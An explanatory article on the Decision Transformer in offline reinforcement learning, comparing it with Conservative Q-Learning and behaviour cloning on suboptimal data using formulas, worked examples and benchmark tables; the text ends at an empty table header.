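# The Decision Transformer and suboptimal data: how conditioning on returns works and whether it makes learning more robust

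## Learning from recorded behaviour: offline reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions over time to collect as much reward as possible. A learner usually improves by acting, observing the result and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning, it cannot try out actions and must work out how to act from a fixed record of earlier behaviour, such as a hospital's treatment histories or the logs of a robot arm. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) points to health care as a setting where this may be the only workable approach, because no clinic would let a partly trained program experiment on patients.

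Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed one method for offline reinforcement learning in *Decision Transformer*. It handles recorded behaviour much as a language model handles text, training a network to predict the next action from the history so far and the total reward that followed. Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023), in *When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, compared it with two established methods and reported that it copes better when the record contains a lot of poor behaviour. They also offered an explanation, which is harder to establish than the result itself.

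### States, actions and returns

At each step of a task, the learner observes a *state*, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, and picks an *action*, such as the forces to apply to them. The environment then moves to a new state and gives a *reward*, which is a single number. A *policy* is a rule for picking actions, and it usually assigns a probability to each action in each state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states, actions and rewards from one run through the task, and its *return* is the sum of those rewards. Whatever produced the recorded trajectories is called the *behaviour policy*, even if it was several policies or several people. Data are *suboptimal* when their returns are well below the best achievable.

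A policy has to depart from the recorded behaviour to do better than it. Levine and colleagues describe offline learning as answering "what if" questions, such as what would have happened had the robot done something else. A learner that can practise finds out by trying, but an offline learner has to estimate the answer from similar cases, and the record has none for some actions. If no recorded trajectory comes near the high-reward part of a task, the learner may be unable to find that part.

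### Behaviour cloning

A delivery robot moves along a corridor with three junctions, A, B and C. At each junction it can go straight or turn. Going straight at C delivers the parcel and earns a reward of 10. Every other move earns nothing, and a turn ends the run. In all three recorded trajectories, the robot goes straight at A and B. At C, it goes straight in one and turns in the other two, so the returns are 10, 0 and 0.

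Behaviour cloning trains a policy to reproduce the recorded action in each state and ignores reward. The cloned robot goes straight at C one time in three, so its average return is 3.3, the same as the average in the recorded data. Filtered behaviour cloning first removes the weaker trajectories. If it keeps only the best of the three, the clone goes straight every time and earns 10.

Even when every recorded action is right, a small slip can take a cloned policy into a state that the record does not cover, where further slips are likely. Suppose the clone errs with probability ε per step on familiar states. Levine and colleagues cite a result by Ross and colleagues that the best general bound on the number of mistakes over H steps grows with H²ε. If an expert could label the states that the clone reaches, the bound would grow only with Hε. For a run of a hundred steps with an error rate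 of one in a hundred, the first bound is about a hundred mistakes and the second is about one.

### Value learning and bootstrapping

Value learning makes use of the rewards. For each state *s* and action *a*, it estimates the reward still to come if the robot takes *a* now and acts well afterwards. The usual symbol for this estimate is *Q(s, a)*. The estimates come from *bootstrapping*, which means updating each one from the estimate at the next step:

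$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the next state, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. With γ set to 1 and every estimate starting at zero, repeated passes over the delivery robot's record give these figures:

| | Straight at A | Straight at B | Straight at C | Turn at C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
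| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After pass 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| After pass 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| After pass 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Each pass carries the reward back one junction. A policy that follows the final estimates goes straight when it reaches C and earns 10, although most of the record ends in a wrong turn. In a trajectory of 150 steps with its only reward at the end, the same scheme would need 150 passes before the estimate for the first action reflected that reward.

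Errors spread backwards in the same way. No recorded trajectory turns at B, but a neural network still estimates the return for that action by extrapolating from the actions it trained on. Suppose its estimate is 14. Because the update takes the maximum over actions, the next pass copies 14 into the estimate for going straight at A, and the resulting policy turns at B and earns nothing. A robot that could practise would make the turn once, get no reward and correct the estimate, but a robot learning offline can't. The errors don't cancel out, because the maximum picks whichever estimate happens to be too high, and each inflated estimate becomes the target for the step before it.

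*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes experiments by Fujimoto and colleagues in which standard value-learning algorithms, trained on a fixed dataset, did worse than the mediocre policy that had produced the data. The gap widened as the dataset grew.

### Conservative Q-Learning

Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) is the value-learning method in Bhargava and colleagues' comparison. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, designed it to hold down the estimates for actions that the data lack. It adds a penalty to the usual bootstrapping error:

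$$\min_Q \; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi_\beta(a|s)}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a,s'\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big]$$

The squared term is ordinary bootstrapping. It measures how far each estimate lies from its target *y*, the reward plus the discounted estimate at the next step, averaged over the dataset 𝒟. The bracket after α is the penalty. Its logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum over all actions, so minimising it pushes down the highest estimates. The penalty subtracts the average estimate for the actions that the behaviour policy (π̂<sub>β</sub>) took, so minimising the penalty pushes those estimates up.

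At junction B, where the estimates are 10 for going straight and 14 for turning, the penalty is about 4.02, and nearly all the downward pressure is on the estimate for turning. Once that estimate has dropped to 5, the penalty is below 0.01 and the pressure nearly disappears. The user chooses the penalty's weight, α.

Kumar and colleagues proved that if α is large enough, CQL's estimate of a policy's value is, with high probability, no higher than the true value. With more data, a smaller α is enough. The guarantee applies to the average over the policy's actions, so the estimate for any single action may still be too high.

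### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence on how the Decision Transformer handles poor data comes from three collections of recorded behaviour, each flawed in a different way.

*D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) provides datasets for simulated tasks, so that anyone can train a policy offline and then test it in the simulation. In the locomotion tasks, the policy has to make a simulated body run, either the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d or the HalfCheetah. For the *medium* data, the team trained a policy online, stopped the training early and recorded a million steps of the policy's behaviour. Chen and colleagues put this policy's score at about a third of an expert's. The *medium-replay* data contain every step the agent took while training to that level, about 100,000 for HalfCheetah and Walker2d and 200,000 for Hopper. The *medium-expert* data combine a million medium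 steps with a million expert steps. The medium data are therefore consistently mediocre, while the medium-replay data range from very poor to mediocre and half of the medium-expert data are excellent.

Results on D4RL appear as a normalised score:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{policy's return} - \text{random policy's return}}{\text{expert's return} - \text{random policy's return}}$$

A score of 0 matches the performance of random actions and 100 matches that of an expert, though scores can slightly exceed 100. The locomotion tasks are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same effect. Fu and colleagues list randomness in the environment among the features of real problems that their benchmark does not explore in depth. *Minari* (2026), a public library of recorded behaviour, still includes 31 of the datasets.

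Robomimic is a benchmark of robot-arm tasks. Its *machine-generated* data cover two of them, lifting a cube (Lift) and moving a drinks can into a bin (Can). To produce these data, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues trained an agent on each task, saved a copy every 600,000 steps, and recorded 300 attempts by each copy (*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, 2021). Five copies for Lift and thirteen for Can gave 1,500 and 3,900 trajectories. (Bhargava and colleagues give the size as 300 trajectories, which matches the number recorded from a single copy.) Most copies had a success rate of zero and the last few reached 70 to 80 per cent, so most of the trajectories are failures.

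The human data in Robomimic have a milder flaw. For a typical task, one experienced operator supplied 200 *proficient-human* demonstrations, and six operators of varying skill supplied 50 each for the *multi-human* set. Weaker operators miss grasps and take longer. On the Can task, the two best operators averaged 143 steps per demonstration and the two worst averaged 304. The reward depends only on completing the task, so a clumsy demonstration can earn as much as a neat one, and Mandlekar and colleagues treat length as a proxy for quality. Robotics researchers still use the multi-human sets. *RoMAN-Flow* (2026), for example, uses them to train robot arms to act from camera images.

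The Atari replay data record entire training histories. Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019), in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained five agents on each of 60 video games with DQN, a value-learning algorithm, and kept all of the roughly 50 million steps each agent took. The poor data come from early in training, when the agents knew almost nothing about the game. The data are also partly random, because a quarter of the time the game repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

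On data this plentiful and varied, value learning can work offline without a penalty like CQL's. QR-DQN, one of the algorithms Agarwal and colleagues tested, outscored the fully trained DQN agent on 45 of the 60 games. Studies of the Decision Transformer have mostly used far smaller samples. Chen and colleagues used 1 per cent of the steps, or 500,000 per game, from four games. Bhargava and colleagues used the same games and sample size, and varied the quality of the data by sampling from either the whole training history or only its later stages.

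### The claim and its rivals

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind modern language models. It processes a sequence of items through several layers, each of which recomputes every item as a weighted mixture of itself and the items before it. The weights depend on how closely the items match. A prediction at any point can therefore use anything earlier in the sequence.

Bhargava and colleagues trained the Decision Transformer, CQL and behaviour cloning on varying shares of the D4RL locomotion data. They concluded that the Decision Transformer needs more data than CQL but "scales more robustly with additional suboptimal data". They attributed this to its reliance on returns-to-go, the sums of reward from each step to the end of the trajectory, which they called "more robust to variance in rewards". They observed that its scores did not fall as they added worse trajectories, but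 this could also have other explanations.

Bhargava and colleagues hold that returns-to-go let the network distinguish good trajectories from bad ones and so learn safely from a mixture. A rival view is that the returns only pick out the best trajectories, which filtered behaviour cloning does more simply. Chen and colleagues had already tested this view in their original paper. Defenders of value learning argue that a sound value-based method gets more out of poor data than either approach, because it can evaluate actions individually and combine the good parts of different trajectories.

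## How the Decision Transformer turns returns into a prediction problem

### Forerunners

Value learning predicts the return from an action. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed the reverse, a network that predicts an action from a desired return. The input works as a command, such as "get so much reward within so much time". Any past behaviour can supply training examples, because whatever the learner did was a correct way to earn the reward it earned. A policy trained like this is *return-conditioned*.

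Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into a working algorithm. In its simplest form it only needs counting. Take every recorded stretch of behaviour that starts in state *s*, lasts *h* steps and earns a total of *d*, and count how often each action came first:

$$B(a \mid s, d, h) = \frac{N_a(s,d,h)}{N(s,d,h)}$$

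Their toy example has two actions in the starting state. The first gives a reward of 2 and leads to a state where the only action gives a reward of −1. The second gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. A command to earn 1 in one step therefore selects the second action, and a command to earn 1 in two steps selects the first. Realistic tasks have too many states for counting, so Srivastava and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate the table. A network can also generalise to commands that aren't in the record. For example, a robot that has hit a ball at several strengths might infer that a higher speed takes a harder hit.

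Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, developed a closely related method at the same time. They argued that a trajectory with a mediocre return is still a perfect example of how to earn that return, so supervised learning can use it without expert demonstrations. Their results were substantially better when the desired return multiplied the signals inside each layer than when it was just another input alongside the state, where the network could ignore it. Their method still performed well below the best reinforcement learning algorithms of the time.

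These earlier methods mostly learned online, acting on commands for high returns, adding the new trajectories to their training data and training again. Srivastava and colleagues also kept only the highest-return trajectories for training. Chen and colleagues instead trained once on a fixed dataset. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the Decision Transformer as "essentially" a single iteration of upside-down reinforcement learning.

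*Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) introduced a similar model, the Trajectory Transformer. It predicts states and rewards as well as actions, and it plans by generating several possible futures and keeping those with the most predicted reward. The Decision Transformer predicts only actions and does no planning.

### From a trajectory to a sequence

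The first step is to replace each reward in a trajectory with the return-to-go:

$$\hat R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

If a trajectory has rewards of 1, 0 and 2, its returns-to-go are 3, 2 and 2. The network then receives this sequence:

$$3,\; s_1,\; a_1,\; 2,\; s_2,\; a_2,\; 2,\; s_3,\; a_3$$

Chen and colleagues used returns-to-go because they wanted the policy to act on the reward it should still earn, which past rewards don't indicate. They also left out the discount factor that value learning normally uses. The order of the three items within a step is a convention, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, but the network's input must not include later rewards, states or actions when it predicts an action.

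The network then converts each item into a vector, typically of 128 numbers, using separate learned linear maps for returns, states and actions. If the states are images, an image-processing network replaces the linear map for states. The network also learns a vector for each time step and adds it to the return, state and action vectors from that step. In tasks of fixed length, this timestep vector indicates how much time is left, so the Decision Transformer doesn't need the separate time input used in upside-down reinforcement learning.

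The vectors pass through the layers of a transformer. From each item *i*, a layer computes a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*, and its output is a weighted mixture of values:

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_l}}$$

The weight is large when the query of item *i* matches the key of item *j*. Both sums stop at *i*, a restriction called the *causal mask*. Without it, the network could copy the action it should predict, since that action comes next in the sequence. The next return-to-go would also provide information about the action, because a drop from 3 to 2 shows that the action earned 1. With the mask, the current return-to-go is the network's only direct information about what happened afterwards.

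The network receives only the last *K* steps, or 3*K* items, where *K* is called the *context length*. Chen and colleagues used 20 steps for the D4RL locomotion tasks, 50 for the Atari game Pong and 30 for the other three games. When they cut the context to a single step, the score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 on Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 on Pong, where 100 is the level of a professional player. They suggest that the history helps the network identify which policy produced a trajectory. If so, the network can distinguish good data from bad using recent moves as well as the return-to-go, which makes it harder to credit the Decision Transformer's tolerance of poor data to returns-to-go alone.

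The earlier returns-to-go in the context are redundant in theory. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* that these values add only information about rewards already received. In standard tasks, those rewards don't affect which action is best once the past states and actions are known. Their modified version removes returns from the sequence and uses only the latest one to rescale and shift the network's output just before the action is predicted. The average score over nine D4RL locomotion datasets rose from 75.0 to 82.6.

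Most of the gain seems to come from how the return enters the network, although Wang and colleagues attribute it to removing redundant inputs. When they hid the earlier returns and left the rest of the original network unchanged, the average was only 75.3. This explanation also fits what Kumar, Peng and Levine had found in 2019.

### Training

Training uses stretches of *K* steps from the dataset. At each state in a stretch, the network predicts the recorded action. When actions are continuous, like the forces on a robot's joints, the loss is the mean squared error between the predicted action *â* and the recorded action *a*:

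$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K} \lVert \hat a_t - a_t \rVert^2$$

When actions are discrete, like the buttons in a video game, the network outputs a probability for each one, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the recorded action. Chen and colleagues found that the network did not need to predict states or returns as well.

This loss doesn't favour high returns, because it penalises a wrong prediction equally in a terrible trajectory and an excellent one. The return-to-go only helps the network predict which action came next. The targets are recorded actions, which stay fixed throughout training, whereas in bootstrapping they depend on the network's own estimates. That is how the mistaken estimate of 14 at junction B spread back to junction A in the delivery example. The Decision Transformer can still predict actions badly, but its errors don't become targets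 for other predictions.

Schmidhuber notes that squared error makes a network learn the average of the actions that fit a command. If half the trajectories with a given return go left around an obstacle and half go right, the average action leads straight into it. Štrupl and colleagues point out that a later online version of the Decision Transformer learns a probability distribution over actions instead.

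### Acting

To use the trained policy, someone has to choose a *target return*, which becomes the first return-to-go. The policy picks an action, the environment responds with a reward and a new state, and the program subtracts the reward from the target. If the user asks for 3 and the policy repeats the trajectory above, the run goes like this:

| Step | Return-to-go given to the policy | Reward received | Left to earn |
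|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

If the first action earns no reward, the return-to-go at step 2 is still 3, but the remaining rewards in the recorded trajectory total only 2. If no other recorded trajectory has a return of 3 from there, the network has to extrapolate.

Negative rewards can make this worse, because subtracting them raises the target. Srivastava and colleagues ran into this problem in LunarLander, a simulated landing task, and capped the desired return at an estimate of the highest achievable return. Chen and colleagues' published algorithm has no such cap.

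Choosing the target return also takes some outside knowledge. Chen and colleagues set it to an expert's return for Hopper and Walker2d, but to about half an expert's return for HalfCheetah, because the full return was too far above most of the data. For Atari, they used roughly the highest return in the dataset in two games and roughly five times the highest in the other two. They report that achieved returns were highly correlated with the targets.

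### What a perfect learner would do

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what policy this kind of training would produce with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network. They assumed the logarithmic loss, which is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the proportions in the data. The network would therefore learn how often each action *a* was taken among all the visits to state *s* that led to return *g*. By Bayes' rule, that proportion is

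$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(g \mid s)}$$

For the Decision Transformer, *s* includes the history as well as the current state. The first factor, β(*a*|*s*), is the probability that the behaviour policy takes action *a*. The numerator is the probability of return *g* when the behaviour policy takes that action and then continues as usual. The denominator is the probability of return *g* from that state, averaged over the actions the policy might take. An action becomes more likely if it led to the target return more often than average, and less likely if it did so less often.

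Suppose a delivery robot's record contains 1,000 runs from a junction. The robot went left in 800 of them and delivered the parcel in 80 of those. It went right in the other 200 and delivered in 120. A delivery has a return of 10 and a failure has a return of 0, so the probability of a return of 10 from the junction is 0.2. With a target of 10, the formula gives:

$$\pi(\text{left}) = 0.8 \times \frac{0.1}{0.2} = 0.4, \qquad \pi(\text{right}) = 0.2 \times \frac{0.6}{0.2} = 0.6$$

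The policy still goes left 40 per cent of the time, although going left usually ended in failure. This does no harm if the environment is deterministic, because the policy still has a target of 10 after going left and so takes only actions that led to a delivery. It delivers the parcel every time, whereas the behaviour policy did so in one run out of five. With a target of 0, the same policy would go left 90 per cent of the time and always fail.

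The same reasoning extends to longer tasks. In a deterministic environment, action *a<sub>t</sub>* always leads to the same reward and the same next state. The chance of reaching the target after that action is therefore equal to the chance of earning the remainder from the next state. This makes the numerator at one step equal to the denominator at the next, so they cancel when the probabilities are multiplied along a trajectory:

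$$P(a_1,\dots,a_T \mid s_1) = \frac{\mathbf 1[\text{return} = g]}{P_\beta(g \mid s_1)}\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}\beta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The indicator **1** is 1 if the actions earn exactly *g* and 0 otherwise. The policy therefore keeps the behaviour policy's trajectories that earn *g*, in their original proportions, and drops the rest. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that this policy is optimal if the environment is deterministic, the target is the best achievable return, and the behaviour policy has a nonzero chance of reaching that target from every starting state. When chance affects the outcome, the cancellation no longer holds and the guarantee weakens.

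The formula reweights recorded behaviour and does not search for better actions. If a third exit from the junction led to a return of 20 but the robot had never taken it, β would be zero for that exit, and no target could raise its probability above zero. A target of 20 would make the formula zero divided by zero. A real network would still output some action, but there would be no recorded example to check it against. The Decision Transformer needs no penalty like CQL's to discourage untried actions, because it learns to predict only what the behaviour policy did.

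Extra failures also wouldn't change what a perfect learner predicts for a return of 10. If we add another 1,000 runs in which the robot goes left and fails, the probability of going left in the record rises to 0.9, but the probability of a delivery after going left falls to about 0.044 and the overall probability of a delivery falls to 0.1. The formula still gives 0.4 for going left, because the proportion of runs with a return of 10 that went left has not changed. In this ideal case, poor data neither harm nor help. Any benefit has to come from generalisation, when a network that has seen limited data uses what it learned from poor trajectories to predict actions in good ones.

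### Shortest paths from random walks

Chen and colleagues illustrated their method with the problem of finding the shortest path through a network of points, or nodes. Each step gives a reward of -1 until the walker reaches the goal, so the return-to-go is minus the number of steps left. The training data were 1,000 random walks of 10 steps each on a network with 20 nodes, with no expert examples.

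Random walks can contain good examples. Suppose a walk wanders for seven steps and then reaches the goal in two more. The whole walk is a poor route from its starting node, where the return-to-go is −9. After seven steps, the return-to-go is −2, and the last two steps may well be the shortest route from that node to the goal. The network trains on both parts and learns which moves go with which return.

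In this experiment, the network predicted the returns-to-go as well as the actions, so nobody had to specify a target path length. The procedure multiplied the network's probability for each path length *k* by (11 − *k*)<sup>10</sup>, which gave a path of two steps about 59,000 times the weight of a path of eight. Because the network gives very little probability to impossibly short paths, this procedure tends to pick the shortest length that the data make plausible.

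The generated paths were almost as short as the best possible ones. In 15.8 per cent of cases, the path was new and combined segments from different walks, which researchers call *stitching*. The rest followed segments already in the data. The example shows that good behaviour can be recovered from random data, but mostly by following existing paths. It also relied on a weighting towards high returns that Chen and colleagues did not use in their main experiments, where they set the target return themselves.

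### The 2021 results

Chen and colleagues compared the Decision Transformer with CQL and behaviour cloning on the D4RL locomotion tasks. These are the normalised scores, averaged over three training runs for the Decision Transformer:

| Data | Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | HalfCheetah | 42.6 | 44.4 | 43.1 |
| Medium | Hopper | 67.6 | 58.0 | 63.9 |
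| Medium | Walker2d | 74.0 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| Medium-replay | HalfCheetah | 36.6 | 46.2 | 4.3 |
| Medium-replay | Hopper | 82.7 | 48.6 | 27.6 |
| Medium-replay | Walker2d | 66.6 | 26.7 | 36.9 |
| Medium-expert | HalfCheetah | 86.8 | 62.4 | 59.9 |
| Medium-expert | Hopper | 107.6 | 111.0 | 79.6 |
| Medium-expert | Walker2d | 108.1 | 98.7 | 36.6 |
| Average | | 74.7 | 63.9 | 47.7 |

The Decision Transformer beat CQL on five of the nine datasets. About three quarters of its lead in average score comes from two of them, the medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker2d. On the medium data, which came from one mediocre policy, the Decision Transformer and behaviour cloning both average 61.4. This may be because, under the reweighting formula, the return gives little information about which action to take when most trajectories come from the same policy and earn similar returns. The medium-replay and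 medium-expert data mix good and bad behaviour, so the return is more informative there, and the Decision Transformer scores far higher than plain behaviour cloning. Its lead over filtered behaviour cloning is much less clear.

On the 1 per cent sample of the Atari data, a score of 100 represents a professional player and 0 a random policy:

| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Behaviour cloning |
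|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 ± 97.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 ± 61.7 |
| Qbert | 15.1 ± 11.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 ± 14.7 |
| Pong | 106.1 ± 8.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 ± 20.0 |
| Seaquest | 2.4 ± 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.1 ± 0.3 |

Chen and colleagues describe these results as comparable to CQL's in three of the four games. In the fourth, Qbert, CQL scored about seven times as high. The Decision Transformer's lead on Breakout is smaller than the spread between its training runs, and its scores on Qbert and Seaquest are close to those of behaviour cloning. QR-DQN, the value-learning algorithm that did well on the full replay data, scored between 1.4 and 21.1 on this small sample.

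Chen and colleagues took the CQL scores in both tables from the original CQL paper and did not run CQL on these datasets themselves, so differences in implementation and tuning may account for part of the gap. A lead over CQL also does not imply a lead over value learning in general. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, a later value-learning method called Implicit Q-Learning scores 94.7 on the Hopper medium-replay dataset and 73.9 on the Walker2d one. Both scores are higher than the Decision Transformer's, and these two datasets gave it most of its lead in 2021.

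## The case that returns-to-go make learning robust to poor data

### The argument

Supporters of the Decision Transformer give two reasons why it should cope well with poor data. One is that the return-to-go labels each recorded action with the outcome that followed, and these labels distinguish good trajectories from bad ones when the network trains on both. The other is that the method doesn't use bootstrapping, so errors can't spread backwards from one estimate to the next.

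Bhargava and colleagues rely mainly on the labelling argument. Wang and colleagues similarly describe returns-to-go as a way to tell good trajectories from bad during training and to guide the policy afterwards.

Chen and colleagues put more weight on the absence of bootstrapping. They argue that bootstrapping passes rewards back to earlier steps slowly and that unrelated rewards can obscure them, whereas attention can link distant steps directly. However, because of the causal mask, the network can learn what an early action eventually earned only from the return-to-go.

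Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) formalized the argument about bootstrapping in *Free from Bellman Completeness*. Each round of bootstrapping produces a new set of estimates, and the network has to be able to represent every set, not only the final one. This requirement is called *Bellman completeness*. Zhou and colleagues constructed a family of tasks in which the final estimates follow a simple pattern but the rewards are irregular. If all the estimates start at zero, the first round sets each one equal to the immediate reward, so the network has to represent the irregular rewards before it can reach the simple final estimates. For a two-layer network, the number of hidden units required grows in proportion to the number of states. A return-conditioned policy needs a fixed number, because it only has to represent the best actions.

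The theorem applies to specially constructed deterministic tasks with data that include an optimal trajectory. It supports the claim that learning can be easier without bootstrapping, but it does not show what happens as poor trajectories outnumber good ones.

### A worked example of added poor data

Suppose a task consists of one decision. In 20 of 100 recorded trajectories, the behaviour policy takes action A and earns a return of 10. In the other 80, it takes action B and earns 2. Someone then adds 900 more trajectories, all with action B.

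| | 100 trajectories | 1,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories with action A (return 10) | 20 | 20 |
| Trajectories with action B (return 2) | 80 | 980 |
| Cloned policy's chance of choosing A | 20% | 2% |
| Cloned policy's average return | 3.6 | 2.16 |
| Ideal return-conditioned policy's chance of choosing A, with a target of 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Share of the training examples that show A | 20% | 2% |

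Behaviour cloning's chance of choosing A falls tenfold. The ideal return-conditioned policy is unaffected, as it was when extra failures were added to the delivery robot's record. Filtered behaviour cloning is between the two. If it keeps the top 20 per cent of trajectories, it always chooses A before the addition. Afterwards, that 20 per cent contains 20 trajectories with A and 180 with B, so it chooses A only 10 per cent of the time unless someone tightens the filter.

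An ideal value learner would also be unaffected, since its estimates would stay at 10 for A and 2 for B. The example therefore shows an advantage over cloning but not over value learning. An advantage over value learning could only come from longer tasks, where estimates must pass through many steps.

A real network has no such guarantee, because A's share of the training loss also falls tenfold. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) analyses this problem for behaviour cloning. A behaviour with more examples carries more weight in the loss, and in the worst case, all the remaining error falls on a single rare behaviour. The same reasoning applies here. Suppose training stops when the average logarithmic loss is 0.01, and all of it comes from A's examples. The loss on those examples is then 0.05 in the small dataset and 0.5 in the large one. With a target of 10,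 the network would choose A 95 per cent of the time after training on the small dataset, but only 61 per cent of the time after training on the large one. More training or a larger network could close this gap, but the average loss doesn't show that it exists.

The theoretical guarantee also weakens. The error bound that Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved for limited data grows with the inverse of *return coverage*, the probability that the data contain the target return from a given state. In the example, this inverse rises from 5 to 50.

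Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found signs of this problem in the D4RL locomotion data. They argued that when most trajectories have low returns, the network gets too little practice at acting on high ones. Their remedy was to group the trajectories by return and sample the high-return groups more often during training. These are the Decision Transformer's average scores over the three tasks:

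| Data | Ordinary sampling | More high-return trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 58.0 | 58.6 |
| Medium-replay | 48.1 | 58.1 |
| Medium-expert | 94.1 | 99.1 |
| Average | 66.7 | 71.9 |

Sampling poor trajectories less often helped most on the medium-replay data, which contain the most poor behaviour. If returns-to-go fully protected the network from these trajectories, the change would have made little difference. The result is somewhat noisy, because most of the gain comes from Hopper, where scores under ordinary sampling varied widely between training runs.

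### Training on the best and worst trajectories

Bhargava and colleagues tested the effect of poor data by ranking the trajectories in the medium-replay and medium-expert datasets by return. They trained the Decision Transformer, CQL and behaviour cloning on the best X per cent, for various values of X, and did the same with the worst X per cent. They repeated each training run five times.

CQL needed less of the good data to reach its highest score, about the best 5 per cent of trajectories compared with about 20 per cent for the Decision Transformer. But on the medium-replay data, CQL's average score fell as the share of trajectories used grew from 20 to 80 per cent, with marked declines on Hopper and Walker2d. The Decision Transformer's score rose or levelled off as worse trajectories were added. Behaviour cloning did best with the top 20 to 40 per cent and then deteriorated badly, which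 is consistent with the worked example.

Bhargava and colleagues base their main claim on these curves. They suggest that CQL declined because the behaviour policy moved further from the best policy, or because bootstrapping could spread the values of high-return states less often. They write that the Decision Transformer was more stable "likely because" returns-to-go let it distinguish trajectories of different quality.

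Although the Decision Transformer's score was stable, it averaged 65.2 with all the medium-replay data, while CQL averaged 78.4. For someone who has the whole dataset and can't sort it, CQL is the better choice on these tasks, even though it might have scored higher with less data.

The decline may also be partly due to CQL's settings, which Bhargava and colleagues took unchanged from an existing implementation. These settings include α, the weight of CQL's penalty. The right α depends on the amount of data, so a value that suits the full dataset may not suit a small or unusually good part of it.

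The Decision Transformer and CQL were closer when trained on the worst trajectories. On the medium-replay data, the Decision Transformer learned 33 per cent faster than CQL on average, and on the medium-expert data the two performed similarly. The labelling argument doesn't easily explain an advantage here. Bhargava and colleagues list a single target return for each task, such as 3,600 for Hopper. If they used the same targets throughout, a policy trained only on the worst trajectories had few or no examples near its target, so it must have been extrapolating.

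### Adding random behaviour

In another experiment, Bhargava and colleagues doubled the size of each dataset by adding random behaviour. In one version, a policy acted entirely at random from the usual starting states, which added poor behaviour near the start of the task. In the other, a trained Decision Transformer acted for several steps, took one random action and then carried on, which spread the poor behaviour throughout the task.

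Averaged over tasks and both methods, the Decision Transformer and CQL each lost less than 10 per cent of their original score. Behaviour cloning generally lost more. It held up only on Robomimic's machine-generated data, probably because most of those trajectories were already failures.

CQL's average combines large losses and large gains. When Bhargava and colleagues added fully random trajectories to the proficient-human demonstrations, its success rate fell by at least 80 per cent on Lift but nearly doubled on Can. It also improved on the medium-expert data for Hopper. Random data can help a value learner because they provide evidence about actions missing from the original data. The Decision Transformer was steadier from task to task, which was its clearest advantage over CQL in the experiment.

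The test was fairly mild. Doubling the dataset only halves the original trajectories' share of the loss, whereas the worked example cut A's share tenfold. The second kind of random data also consisted mostly of competent actions by a Decision Transformer, which may be particularly easy for another Decision Transformer to learn from.

### Delaying the reward

Both arguments imply that the Decision Transformer should do well when rewards arrive late. Chen and colleagues tested this with a task called Key-to-Door. The agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room and ends in a room with a door. It gets a reward for reaching the door only if it picked up the key. The training data came from random actions, which succeed 3.1 per cent of the time.

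After training on 1,000 of these trajectories, the Decision Transformer succeeded 71.8 per cent of the time, compared with 13.1 per cent for CQL and 1.4 per cent for behaviour cloning. With 10,000 trajectories, its success rate rose to 94.6 per cent, while CQL's barely changed. This is strong evidence that returns can help a policy learn good behaviour from very poor data. But cloning only the successful trajectories worked equally well, so the policy may not need to receive the return as an input.

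Chen and colleagues also created a delayed-reward version of the Hopper data, which kept the same states and actions but moved each trajectory's whole return to its last step. The Decision Transformer's score dropped by between 0.3 and 7 points across the three datasets. CQL's score fell below 10 on all three, including from 111.0 to 9.0 on the medium-expert data.

Bhargava and colleagues extended this test to all three locomotion tasks. These are the average scores:

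| Data | Decision Transformer, original | Decision Transformer, delayed | CQL, original | CQL, delayed | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
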